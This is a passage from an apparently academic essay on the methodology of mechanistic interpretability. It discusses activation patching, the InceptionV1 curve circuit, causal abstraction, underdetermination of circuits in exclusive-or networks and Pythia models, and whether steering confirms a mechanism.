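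When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they obtained nearly the same figures, with about 70 per cent of answers switched in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. That conclusion is too strong, because the MLP's activity differs clearly between the two orders along the disconnected part of the direction. The information is present, and the low score is evidence that the model doesn't use it. In the same search, no single head in layer 8 switched any answers, and the two that Wang and colleagues had identified there together switched fewer than 20 per cent, which suggests that the signal is spread over many heads.

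Wu and colleagues' criticism is strongest against a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues learned directions in GPT-2 XL that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. But they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction could work just by following the rule "return the source's answer", which isn't an interesting hypothesis about how the model recalls facts. A direction for a landmark's location should also work on landmarks that were not used to find it.

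### What the two sides now share

Christopher Potts, a co-author of the reply, has since worked on a broader version of the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching often puts a network into states it never reaches by itself. Suppose its natural activity fills a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, some will fall outside the natural activity unless it fills a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured such departures in practice for three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

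Grant and colleagues consider a patched state's departure from natural states harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. It can be harmful if it opens a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or if it changes behaviour in untested situations. They count the dormant directions reported in 2023 as one such case. They also added a penalty to the search to favour patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy, though they call it only a first step.

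In their view, whether a departure matters depends on the claim. This largely settles the argument over the word "illusion". In the example, the patch to (0, 1) changes the output, so it supports a claim about control. It also reveals something about how the network would respond in a state it doesn't normally enter, which is what Wu and colleagues mean by latent causal structure. It doesn't support the claim that the unmodified network uses this direction to communicate the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their 2026 survey and recommend testing the disconnected and dormant parts separately. If the two parts have an effect only in combination, the researcher should doubt that she has found the route the unmodified network uses. She should also patch the whole component and look for directions in the residual stream, where a signal is less likely to bypass the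 patch.

### Testing a role against a rival

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to derive predictions from a proposed operation. These predictions are most useful when a specific rival account contradicts them. Suppose a researcher thinks that a head copies the recipient's name. A plausible rival is that the head signals the name's position and a later head copies it. Ablating the first head lowers the logit of "Mary" on either account.

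The base prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The researcher writes down what should happen, then replaces the head's output at the final word with its output on each of three other prompts.

| Source prompt | If the head copies the name | If the head signals the position |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a book to" | No change | No change |
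| "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" | No change | Shift towards "John" |
| "Susan and Peter went to the store. Peter gave a bottle of milk to" | Shift towards "Susan" | No change |

The first prompt is a control that keeps the names and their order, so a large change would mean the patch has some general effect, as in Quirke's arithmetic experiments. In the second prompt, the recipient is still Mary, but her name comes second. A head that copies names would send the same name as before, while a head that signals position would now direct later heads to the second name, which in the base prompt is "John". The third prompt changes the names and keeps the position, so the predictions reverse.

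The researcher should decide in advance how large a shift counts as a change, repeat the test with many names and sentences, and record the logits of all the names involved. She should also measure the head's own contribution, since self-repair can hide a real effect on the final answer. If the second and third patches both shift the answer, the head probably sends both kinds of information, and she can look for separate directions that carry them. If neither patch shifts the answer, she has no support for either role.

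A clear result for copying would still leave other explanations to rule out. A head that promotes every name in the prompt would also raise the logit of "Susan" in the third test, but it would raise the logit of "Peter" as well, so we could detect it by checking the two logits separately. Checking whether the head favours the first name mentioned would require another test, with "Peter and Susan went to the store. Peter gave a bottle of milk to" as the source. The head should still promote "Susan" if it copies the recipient's name, but "Peter" if it favours the first name.

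## Combining evidence into an explanation of a whole circuit

Even a well-tested account of one head's role explains only one step in producing an answer. To explain a whole circuit, a researcher also has to say what the other parts do and how they work together. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) describe how researchers could reach such explanations. They advocate a form of mechanistic interpretability in which researchers combine several kinds of evidence and try to rule out rival explanations.

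### What separate methods leave out

Kästner and Crook think most research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many explanation methods and match each one to a situation. One popular method, LIME, approximates a classifier's behaviour around a single decision with a simple weighted sum. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, LIME might show that the applicant's low income counted heavily against her. A counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have accepted her application if she had earned £3,000 more.

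Kästner and Crook grant that these methods are useful. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations tell people what they could change. But neither method describes how the network gets from the application to the decision, so neither helps much in predicting what it will do with an unfamiliar kind of application. Collecting more results of this sort isn't enough, because each method provides one kind of information, just as an EEG records electrical potentials but can't reveal the brain's anatomy. Someone still has to work out how the results fit together.

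They want a holistic explanation, which captures the entire functional structure of a trained network. This is more than a "global" explanation in the usual sense. A graph of how the bank model's average prediction changes with income describes the whole model's behaviour, but not its parts.

They want this mainly for safety reasons. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, and Kästner and Crook think this takes detailed knowledge of how the systems work inside. That is debatable, since doctors learn a great deal about a drug's benefits and dangers from trials, sometimes without knowing its mechanism. Kästner and Crook would reply that a network can receive far more kinds of input than anyone could test, so testing alone can't rule out unexpected failures.

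To get a holistic explanation, they recommend going back and forth among decomposition and localisation, the strategies Bechtel and Richardson described, and recomposition, which means rebuilding the system from its parts. Suppose researchers split the recognition of cars into finding wheels, windows and bodywork. If they then find no unit for wheels, but several for circles and dark rims, they should revise the split. If they build a network from the revised parts and it can't recognise cars, something is still missing. The parts can be neurons, circuits, or patterns spread over many neurons.

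On this view, mechanistic interpretability differs from other research in how it coordinates its methods, so even a LIME result could contribute to it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead defines the field by the kind of explanation it seeks and requires, among other things, that explanations be falsifiable. An explanation meets this requirement if some possible result would count against it. Kästner and Crook demand more, because they also want researchers to carry out tests that a false explanation would be likely to fail.

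### The curve circuit in InceptionV1

Their main example is a group of ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each patch matches them. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues found that the network had learned to detect curves without being programmed to do so.

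They started with feature visualisation, one of the methods Freiesleben criticises, and used the resulting images to sort the neurons of the first five layers into families, such as edges, colour contrasts, lines and curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the images for the curve family always showed curves, even when the researchers adjusted the procedure to favour variety.

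The researchers then looked at how one of these neurons responded to real photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The strongest responses mostly came from clear curves at the neuron's preferred orientation. But many of the images that activated it most were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. More generally, Kästner and Crook note, the neurons might have specialised in a limited set of curved objects rather than in curves in general.

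To rule out this rival explanation, the researchers drew curves of varying radius and orientation. These simple drawings raised the neuron's activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, which would be surprising if it detected only clocks. Changing the colour of the curve or filling it in made little difference. They also tried angles, in case the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated it less than curves did, and its response grew as the corner was rounded off.

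The evidence from photographs is less clear. Since strong responses are rare, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of activity by how often it occurs, so that 90 responses of size 10 count as much as 3 of size 300. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, and they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. But they used a visualisation based on the network's own activity to find them, so this defence isn't fully independent of the hypothesis. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

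The experiments so far test what the neurons respond to. To find out how the network builds these neurons, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced the connections back to the input. The earliest layers detect edges at particular orientations, later ones combine these into lines and simple curves, and the fifth layer combines those into the final curve detectors. Each detector has positive weights for lines that run along its curve. For an arch, these are rising lines on the left, horizontal lines at the top and falling lines on the right. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but its ten curve neurons are rotated versions of nearly the same design, so a few sentences can describe them all.

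Olah then tested this description by writing a short program that built a copy of the circuit, setting the weights of an empty network from the description without looking at the original weights. When the researchers showed both networks the same drawn curves, the copy's neurons responded roughly as the original's did across a range of radii and orientations. The copy was less robust to colour and texture than the original.

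### What the matching copy tests

Kästner and Crook call this copy a severe test of the researchers' account of the circuit, using a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would probably not have agreed so well if it were false. For example, a photograph of a clock is a poor test of whether a neuron detects curves, because a clock detector would respond to it too. A plain drawn arc is a more severe test, since a clock detector would probably respond to it weakly or not at all.

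The copy tests some hypotheses more severely than others. One hypothesis is that the researchers' recipe is sufficient for detecting curves. If it weren't, the copy would almost certainly have failed, since hand-set weights are very unlikely to detect curves by luck. The match is therefore strong evidence that the recipe is sufficient, at least for drawn curves.

Kästner and Crook need a different hypothesis, that InceptionV1 itself uses this recipe. The copy tests this severely only if the match would have been unlikely had InceptionV1 detected curves in some other way. But the match could still have been quite likely, because any two good curve detectors should respond similarly to curves. For example, one computer program might sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in turn, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. The same two methods would agree for every other range starting at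 1, so no number of matching answers would show that the programs work the same way.

The second hypothesis still has some support. Olah's copy used the same arrangement of layers as the original, which limits how differently the two could work. More importantly, the researchers had found the recipe by reading the original's weights, which are better evidence of how InceptionV1 works than the copy's behaviour is. The copy provides a check on that reading, because people can easily see a pattern in thousands of weights that wouldn't detect curves by itself. Together, the weights and the copy make a good case that the recipe describes an important part of how the original detects curves.

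Researchers could run more severe tests by comparing the line detectors in the middle of the two networks, or by damaging corresponding parts of each and checking whether the curve neurons fail in the same way. They could also put the copied neurons into InceptionV1 and check whether it still classifies photographs correctly. This test would be demanding because later layers may depend on the colour and texture information that the copy handles badly.

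Looking for shared quirks would also help. The original curve detectors respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers considered several explanations for this "combing" and found none clearly better than the others. If a copy showed the same quirk without being designed to, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than agreement on ordinary curves, because there would be no particular reason to expect combing from a different method of detecting curves.

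A copy can also match the neurons its designers chose to reproduce even if their list is incomplete. The ten curve neurons leave gaps at some orientations, which the researchers explained partly by other neurons that respond to two different curves. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and found additional curve features that fill several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron broke down mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder sparser, so it may have been an artefact.

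Gorton calls this a very early report based on examples. It shows which stimuli activate the new features, but not whether later layers use them. The result still suggests that neurons were not quite the right parts for a complete account of curve detection. Copying the neurons successfully could not have revealed this, because the comparison covered only the neurons the researchers had already identified.

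### Six worries about the programme

Kästner and Crook reply briefly to six objections, and some of their replies have much more evidence behind them than others.

The most obvious worry is complexity, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to examine one by one. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers can look for patterns that involve many parameters and recur throughout the network. The curve circuit is evidence for this, because one description covers ten neurons. But curves appear in photographs at every angle, so an image classifier has an obvious use for rotated copies of one detector, and language has no equally obvious counterpart to rotation. Kästner and Crook also point to early work on automating the search for circuits, and suggest that an abstract description may be enough for some purposes. That last suggestion seems right,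 but it weakens their demand for an explanation of the entire functional structure.

Researchers may also lack the concepts to describe what a network does, though they can invent useful ones for unfamiliar features. Ludwig Schubert and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond where fine detail on one side of a patch meets smooth areas on the other. Nobody had predicted such neurons, so the researchers named them "high-low frequency detectors". This example is weaker evidence about deeper layers, where even familiar concepts are harder to apply. One neuron just beyond the curve circuit looks like another curve detector, but photographs suggest that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* calls the choice between such descriptions a judgement call.

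Another objection is that the life sciences are a discouraging model, since neuroscientists still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers know a network's architecture, training data and weights, can perform any experiment on it, and could design future networks to be easier to study. Researchers do have this access to their own models, but the microprocessor study showed that access isn't enough by itself. Designing networks that are easier to study is a hope, and wouldn't help explain the networks already in use.

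Networks may not divide into parts with distinct roles. Kästner and Crook think decomposability comes in degrees and that researchers can find out how decomposable a network is only by trying to decompose it. They take the curve circuit to suggest that modern networks are decomposable enough to make the attempt worthwhile. But the curve circuit was a favourable case. *Curve Detectors* explains that the researchers chose curves partly because artificial curves are easy to generate and because the neurons are close enough to the input to trace every connection. Success under these conditions shows that some parts of some networks are decomposable, but it can't show that this is typical.

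The curve study provides evidence on both sides of the debate about how much work such explanations require. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. But they found curve detectors in every vision model they had explored in detail, which supports Kästner and Crook's claim that findings about one network may transfer to others. Kästner and Crook also cite Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's theoretical argument that systems able to perform a difficult task efficiently should tend to converge on similar solutions. Kästner and Crook suggest, too, that slow research could be an advantage if regulators required some mechanistic explanation before deployment, because it would give democratic politics time to react. But this is a proposal about how to regulate AI, and it gives no reason to think that researchers could meet the requirement.

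The remaining worry is that a network's effects on society depend on who uses it and for what, and an account of its internal parts may not predict them. Kästner and Crook largely concede this, but maintain that mechanistic knowledge should still support better predictions than separate explanation methods do, and that being able to intervene on a system may help people control it after deployment. They do not directly compare the two approaches in a social setting, so this reply has the least evidence behind it.

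### From mechanism to prediction and control

The promise of prediction and control is central to Kästner and Crook's case, because without it mechanistic interpretability might not be worth the effort. They say that mechanistic research improves prediction and control once its explanations are good enough. This is plausible, but they give no general standard for what counts as good enough. They present the curve circuit only as proof that researchers can describe part of a network in detail, so it doesn't settle how good an explanation must be. They don't describe anyone using the circuit to predict or change how InceptionV1 classified a photograph.

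A better example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Gabriel Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of something and to its written name. This makes it easy to see why a label might mislead the model. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

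Knowing about the neurons gives researchers reason to try a specific experiment that ordinary accuracy tests would probably not include, but it doesn't let them predict exactly when the model will fail. For instance, nobody could have inferred from the neurons alone that better-worded captions greatly reduce the problem. Goh's group also couldn't explain how CLIP recognises photographs of San Francisco, because they found neither a neuron for the city nor a simple combination of features that would account for it. In this case, mechanistic research provided a good warning about one kind of failure but no general ability to predict the model's behaviour.

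Self-repair also makes it risky to predict from part of a mechanism, since someone who understood only one component might overestimate the effect of ablating it. The account of the whole system that Kästner and Crook demand would address this, but none exists for InceptionV1, let alone for a large language model.

As examples of control, Kästner and Crook cite work on editing facts in language models and on representation engineering, in which Andy Zou and colleagues find directions for high-level concepts and use them to change a model's output. Kästner and Crook acknowledge in a footnote that Zou and colleagues, who take mechanistic interpretability to mean breaking networks down into circuits, present their method as an alternative to it. Kästner and Crook reasonably use the term more broadly, to include this work. But if researchers can steer a model without knowing its circuits, their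 success doesn't show that knowing the circuits gives them control.

Their position is easier to defend if it is limited to high-stakes uses. They accept that mechanistic research takes much more time, skill and money than applying an existing explanation method, and that for many uses it may not be worth it. They also expect the two approaches to complement each other. For example, an existing method might show that a classifier relies on written labels, and mechanistic research might then reveal which other images would cause the same failure.

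### Rabiza's more limited strategy

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, develops a similar position for explainable AI. He also infers from the matching copy that the researchers' account reflects how the curve circuit is organised, so the same doubt applies. But he claims success only for part of InceptionV1. The network has 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million parameters, and the curve circuit contains about 50,000 of these, or about 1 per cent. Rabiza thinks that mechanistic analysis may in practice remain limited to small subsystems like this one.

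Rabiza also considers whether neural networks are mechanisms. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation must include every relevant part, but descriptions of neural networks usually leave out the chips they run on. In response, he calls these descriptions "mechanism sketches", Piccinini and Craver's term for explanations that omit some structural details. For most questions about a network's behaviour, the omission seems harmless, because the same weights should produce nearly the same outputs on different chips. Rabiza allows for exceptions, such as a large language model running on a phone, where the hardware affects performance.

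Rabiza is more explicit than Kästner and Crook about what a successful decomposition might leave out. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel between knowing a program's parts and their connections, knowing the high-level rules it follows, and knowing what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data. Decomposition helps mainly with the first. Creel doubts that even a map of the parts and connections would help much with a neural network, because its units are so small and numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers can use larger units, such as circuits and features. He concedes that some networks may still be hard to decompose because each part's behaviour depends heavily on many others. For those he suggests network science, which studies the overall pattern of connections without having to assign each part a role.

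His second case study comes from Anthropic, where Trenton Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in 2023 to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Activating particular features also had predictable effects on the model's output.

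Rabiza presents this study as an example of decomposition and localisation, and describes recomposition in general as optional. Kästner and Crook put much more weight on recomposition, and the Anthropic study suggests why. A list of 4,000 accurately labelled features can leave out how the features work together, just as a list of important attention heads can. A researcher who tried to rebuild the computation from the list would probably notice the gap, because her copy wouldn't work.

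## Choosing between circuits that fit the same behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test a researcher runs, a different circuit might have passed them too. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and can't show which is true. For example, exclusive-or takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

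| A | B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two recipes give the same answer for every possible input, so no test of behaviour can separate them. They differ only in their intermediate values, and a researcher can tell them apart by intervening on those values. Suppose both inputs are 0, and the researcher replaces one intermediate value with the value it has when both inputs are 1. Under "A or B, but not both", changing "A or B" to 1 changes the answer to 1, because "not both" is still 1. Under "A without B, or B without A", both intermediate values are 0 for either pair of inputs, so replacing one changes nothing.

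### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction turns this kind of experiment into a general test. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to a separate part of the network. She then patches a part's activity from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is

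score = swaps on which the answers agree / all swaps tested

Exclusive-or has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable. If the answers match on 12 of them, the score is 0.75.

The part of a network matched to a variable can be something other than a group of neurons. The researcher can apply a reversible function to a layer's activity, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the function. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov's team used to look for a signal about name order, uses a rotation as the function, so a variable can correspond to a direction in the layer's activity.

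### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output, computed exclusive-or perfectly. They looked for explanations in two ways, because some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

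Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subset of the neurons and connections as a separate network, and 85 of these computed exclusive-or without error. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested two formulas for exclusive-or and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score on the swaps, including several for each formula.

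These totals overstate the disagreement. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit and the same circuit with an idle connection would count as two. Many interpretations are also closely related. For another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In some, a certain neuron counts as "on" when its activity is above 0.777, and signals that the inputs are not both 1. In others the cut-off is 0.987, and the same neuron signals that exactly one input is 1, which is already the network's answer. The neuron has more than two levels of activity but a logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to choose the cut-off. However, the search for interpretations missed any gate spread over several neurons, so it also undercounted.

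Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

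But exclusive-or is an extremely simple task, and a network with spare neurons can compute it in many ways. When Méloux's team trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, going from one to four, the number of explanations fell. This suggests that networks with less spare capacity have fewer competing explanations, but it doesn't show that large language models have few. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

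### When the matching does the work

Méloux's team matched variables to groups of neurons in a fairly simple way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the matching can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

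- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The assumption about distinct activity is the most important for understanding the result. If every input produces different activity in a layer, a complicated enough matching can work like a lookup table. It can map the activity to the input that produced it, and that input to the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can supply activity that leads to the required answer. Nothing in the network needs to resemble the algorithm, because the matching carries it out. Sutter and colleagues show that newly initialised transformers almost certainly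 meet this assumption if their activity consists of exact real numbers, ignoring the rounding in real computers. They admit that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

A proof that a matching exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also trained matchings on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a small reversible neural network as the matching, the score reached 100 per cent in models of every size whose weights were still random. A model with random weights has no method for doing the task, so the matching must have supplied one.

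The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex matching scored nearly perfectly from the start. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they scored somewhat lower after training than with random weights. These experiments therefore go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

They also show two limits. In a simpler task, comparing two pairs of vectors, one of the three algorithms scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of matching, possibly because the matching network was too small. On the name task, the score was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so the perfect scores depended partly on memorising the names.

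### Different circuits in real language models

Neither study shows how much the rival circuits that researchers find in trained language models differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined this with a copying task. A model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words. It then reads the first five again and has to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits. The search algorithm removes connections one at a time, as long as doing so changes the output very little.

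In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands had on average only 37 per cent of their combined connections in common. Two circuits from the same band had only 38.5 per cent in common, so most of the variation came from the search itself. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

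To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other conditions. Connections that appeared specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

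A negative result like this is informative only if the method could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first word. In six models, ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

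The title's claim of "one mechanism" is still somewhat stronger than the evidence. The researchers also swapped the models' internal state between bands and found that the output followed the source at least 94 per cent of the time in all but the smallest model. But this figure comes from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in the network. By then the state may already contain the answer, however the model found it, as with denoising at the last layer. The shared connections are more persuasive evidence because they contain the attention heads already known for copying repeated sequences, including all 25 heads with the characteristic attention pattern in the largest model.

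The circuits are also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. That seems plausible, and the asymmetry did not appear for subject-verb agreement. Even so, someone with only a circuit found with common words would underestimate how well the model copies rarer ones.

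The study supports part of what Méloux's team found. A search of a real language model returns one of many circuits that fit the same behaviour, which supports Joshi and colleagues' objection to the phrase "the circuit". But the study also eases part of the worry, because the circuits in this case seem to be variations on one way of copying, and nothing suggests that they implement competing algorithms.

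### Restricting the matching

An obvious response to Sutter's theorem is to allow only simple matchings, such as rotations. The experiments give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear matching's score rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, and it came close to perfect only at the end. A good measure of what a model has learned should behave this way. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear matchings but say they can't justify it formally.

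The restriction to linear matchings assumes that networks encode the relevant information linearly, which is still an open question. Researchers have found some information that networks encode non-linearly, and a linear matching could miss it. If a linear search fails, the algorithm may be absent or it may be encoded non-linearly. But a researcher who allows more complex matchings risks finding the algorithm in any network. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who used probes faced much the same dilemma, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of reading it from the network, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

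Linear matchings can also mislead. In Sutter's experiments they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Makelov's team found an effective direction even in a layer with random weights. In the exclusive-or study, the matchings were already simple, yet many rival explanations passed the test. Restricting the matching rules out explanations that depend on a lookup table, but not those that arise because a network has several suitable parts.

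It seems better to judge a matching on cases where memorising wouldn't help. A researcher can test it on names that weren't used to find it, run the same search on a network with random weights, and report how the score changes as the matching becomes more complex. If a rotation scores 95 per cent on new names in the trained model and 50 per cent in the random one, the trained model has evidently contributed something. A score of 95 per cent in both would be no evidence of what the model learned.

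### Demanding more interventions

Many rival explanations remain only because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. In two of the 24 interpretations mentioned above, for example, one neuron signals that the inputs are the same, and another signals that they are not both 1. In one interpretation, the output neuron reverses the "same" signal. In the other, it answers 1 only if the "same" signal is off and the "not both" signal is on. No ordinary input separates the two interpretations, because inputs that differ are never both 1, so the "not both" signal is always on when the "same" signal is off.

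A swap can separate the two interpretations. The researcher runs the network on A = 1 and B = 0, then replaces the activity of the "not both" neuron with its activity when both inputs are 1. If the output neuron only reverses the "same" signal, the answer remains 1. If it needs both signals, the answer changes to 0. Méloux's team required only that interpretations match the circuits' activity on ordinary inputs, so many of the 45,543 interpretations might fail a test like this.

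More swaps won't always be enough to choose between circuits. The 159 matches between formulas and network had already passed every swap of a single variable. Swapping two variables at once might rule out some of them. But if the matching is unrestricted, no number of swaps using values the inputs can produce will help, because Sutter's theorem covers all of them. Researchers have to restrict the matching before additional interventions can help much.

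A researcher can also make the test of each circuit stricter. A subset of a network that can compute exclusive-or by itself is sufficient for the task, but the intact network may not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving components out. Researchers often test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components in place, including those the search rejected, and many incomplete circuits will pass such a lenient test. In the copying study, it raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

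One drawback of swaps, which Grant and colleagues pointed out for patching generally, is that they can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. The exclusive-or network never has its "same" and "not both" signals off together on an ordinary input. The experiment therefore shows how the output neuron is wired, but not how the network gets from its normal inputs to its answers.

### Accepting several decompositions

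A researcher might instead accept more than one explanation. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and they criticise phrases that assume it does, such as "ground truth" features and carving a network at its joints. Biologists study the same animal as an organism, a set of organs and a collection of cells. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and also the product of a lower-level one, in which ion channels open and close, and neither level is more real than the other.

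Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one feature for legal language or separate features for contracts and court judgments. Researchers usually treat this "feature splitting" as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues think it may instead show that the network can be described at several levels of detail. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so a decomposition that works well for controlling outputs might be poor for detecting deception.

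The argument is convincing for descriptions at different levels, because these can all be true. The coarse feature for legal language is active whenever one of the finer ones is, which a researcher can check. The argument doesn't cover the conflicts in the exclusive-or study, because Méloux's team deliberately fixed the explanation's purpose and the simplifications allowed, and still found rivals. If the output neuron depends on the "not both" signal in one account but not in another, at most one account is right about that neuron, whatever anyone's purpose is.

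Williams's own criteria support the same conclusion, since accounts that predict different results for an intervention can't be equally useful for prediction. Pluralism allows a researcher to keep several accounts that agree wherever they overlap, but it isn't a reason to stop testing accounts that disagree.

Having several circuits for the same behaviour is therefore harmless when they make the same predictions about everything the researcher wants to use them for. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict identical results. If the question is which heads do the copying, the differences between most of the copying circuits are harmless, because the known copying heads are concentrated in the part the circuits share. The differences matter for monitoring a particular connection,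 because between 87 and 93 per cent of the connections specific to one condition turned up in only one of that condition's three searches. If a monitor tracked only one of these connections, the model might well copy a word by another route undetected.

The two recipes for exclusive-or would produce different errors if a part of the network broke. If the network computes "A or B, but not both" and the part that carries "A or B" is stuck at 0, the network answers 0 to everything. If it computes "A without B, or B without A" and the part that carries "A without B" is stuck at 0, it gives the wrong answer only when A is 1 and B is 0. Both recipes describe the intact network's behaviour perfectly, but an engineer would need to know which one the network used to predict the damage or repair it.

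## Judging whether steering and editing confirm a mechanism

Knowing how a network works can help an engineer to repair it, but a successful repair may not show that her explanation of the network is right, though it can seem to. Many interpretability papers include a demonstration in which researchers change a network's behaviour by acting on the part that their explanation picks out. For example, they claim to have found where a model stores a fact, they edit the weights there, and the model gives the new answer.

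As with the copy of the curve circuit, the strength of this argument depends on how likely the success would have been if the explanation were wrong.

### Spraying electrons

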